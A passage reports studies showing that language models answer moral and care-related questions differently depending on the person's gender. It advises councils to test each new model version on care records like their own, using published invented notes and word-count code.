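Newer models vary too. Bolzoni and Capraro asked ten models, released between April 2025 and June 2026, whether it would be acceptable to abuse or torture someone to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. GPT-5.5's average answer about torture was 5.44 out of 7 for a man and 1.22 for a woman. Llama 4 Scout always answered 1 and DeepSeek V4-Flash always answered 7, whatever the victim's gender. These questions are very different from care summaries or reference letters, but the answers show that gender can affect models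 from the same period in very different ways. *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking* (2026) applied ten tests to ten leading models and found that their ranking by bias also depended on the test.

A council therefore has to test each new version of a model on care records like its own, because good results on reference letters or from last year's version don't show how the new version will handle those records. Rickman published the invented care notes and the code for the word counts, so a council could start without exposing anyone's real file.
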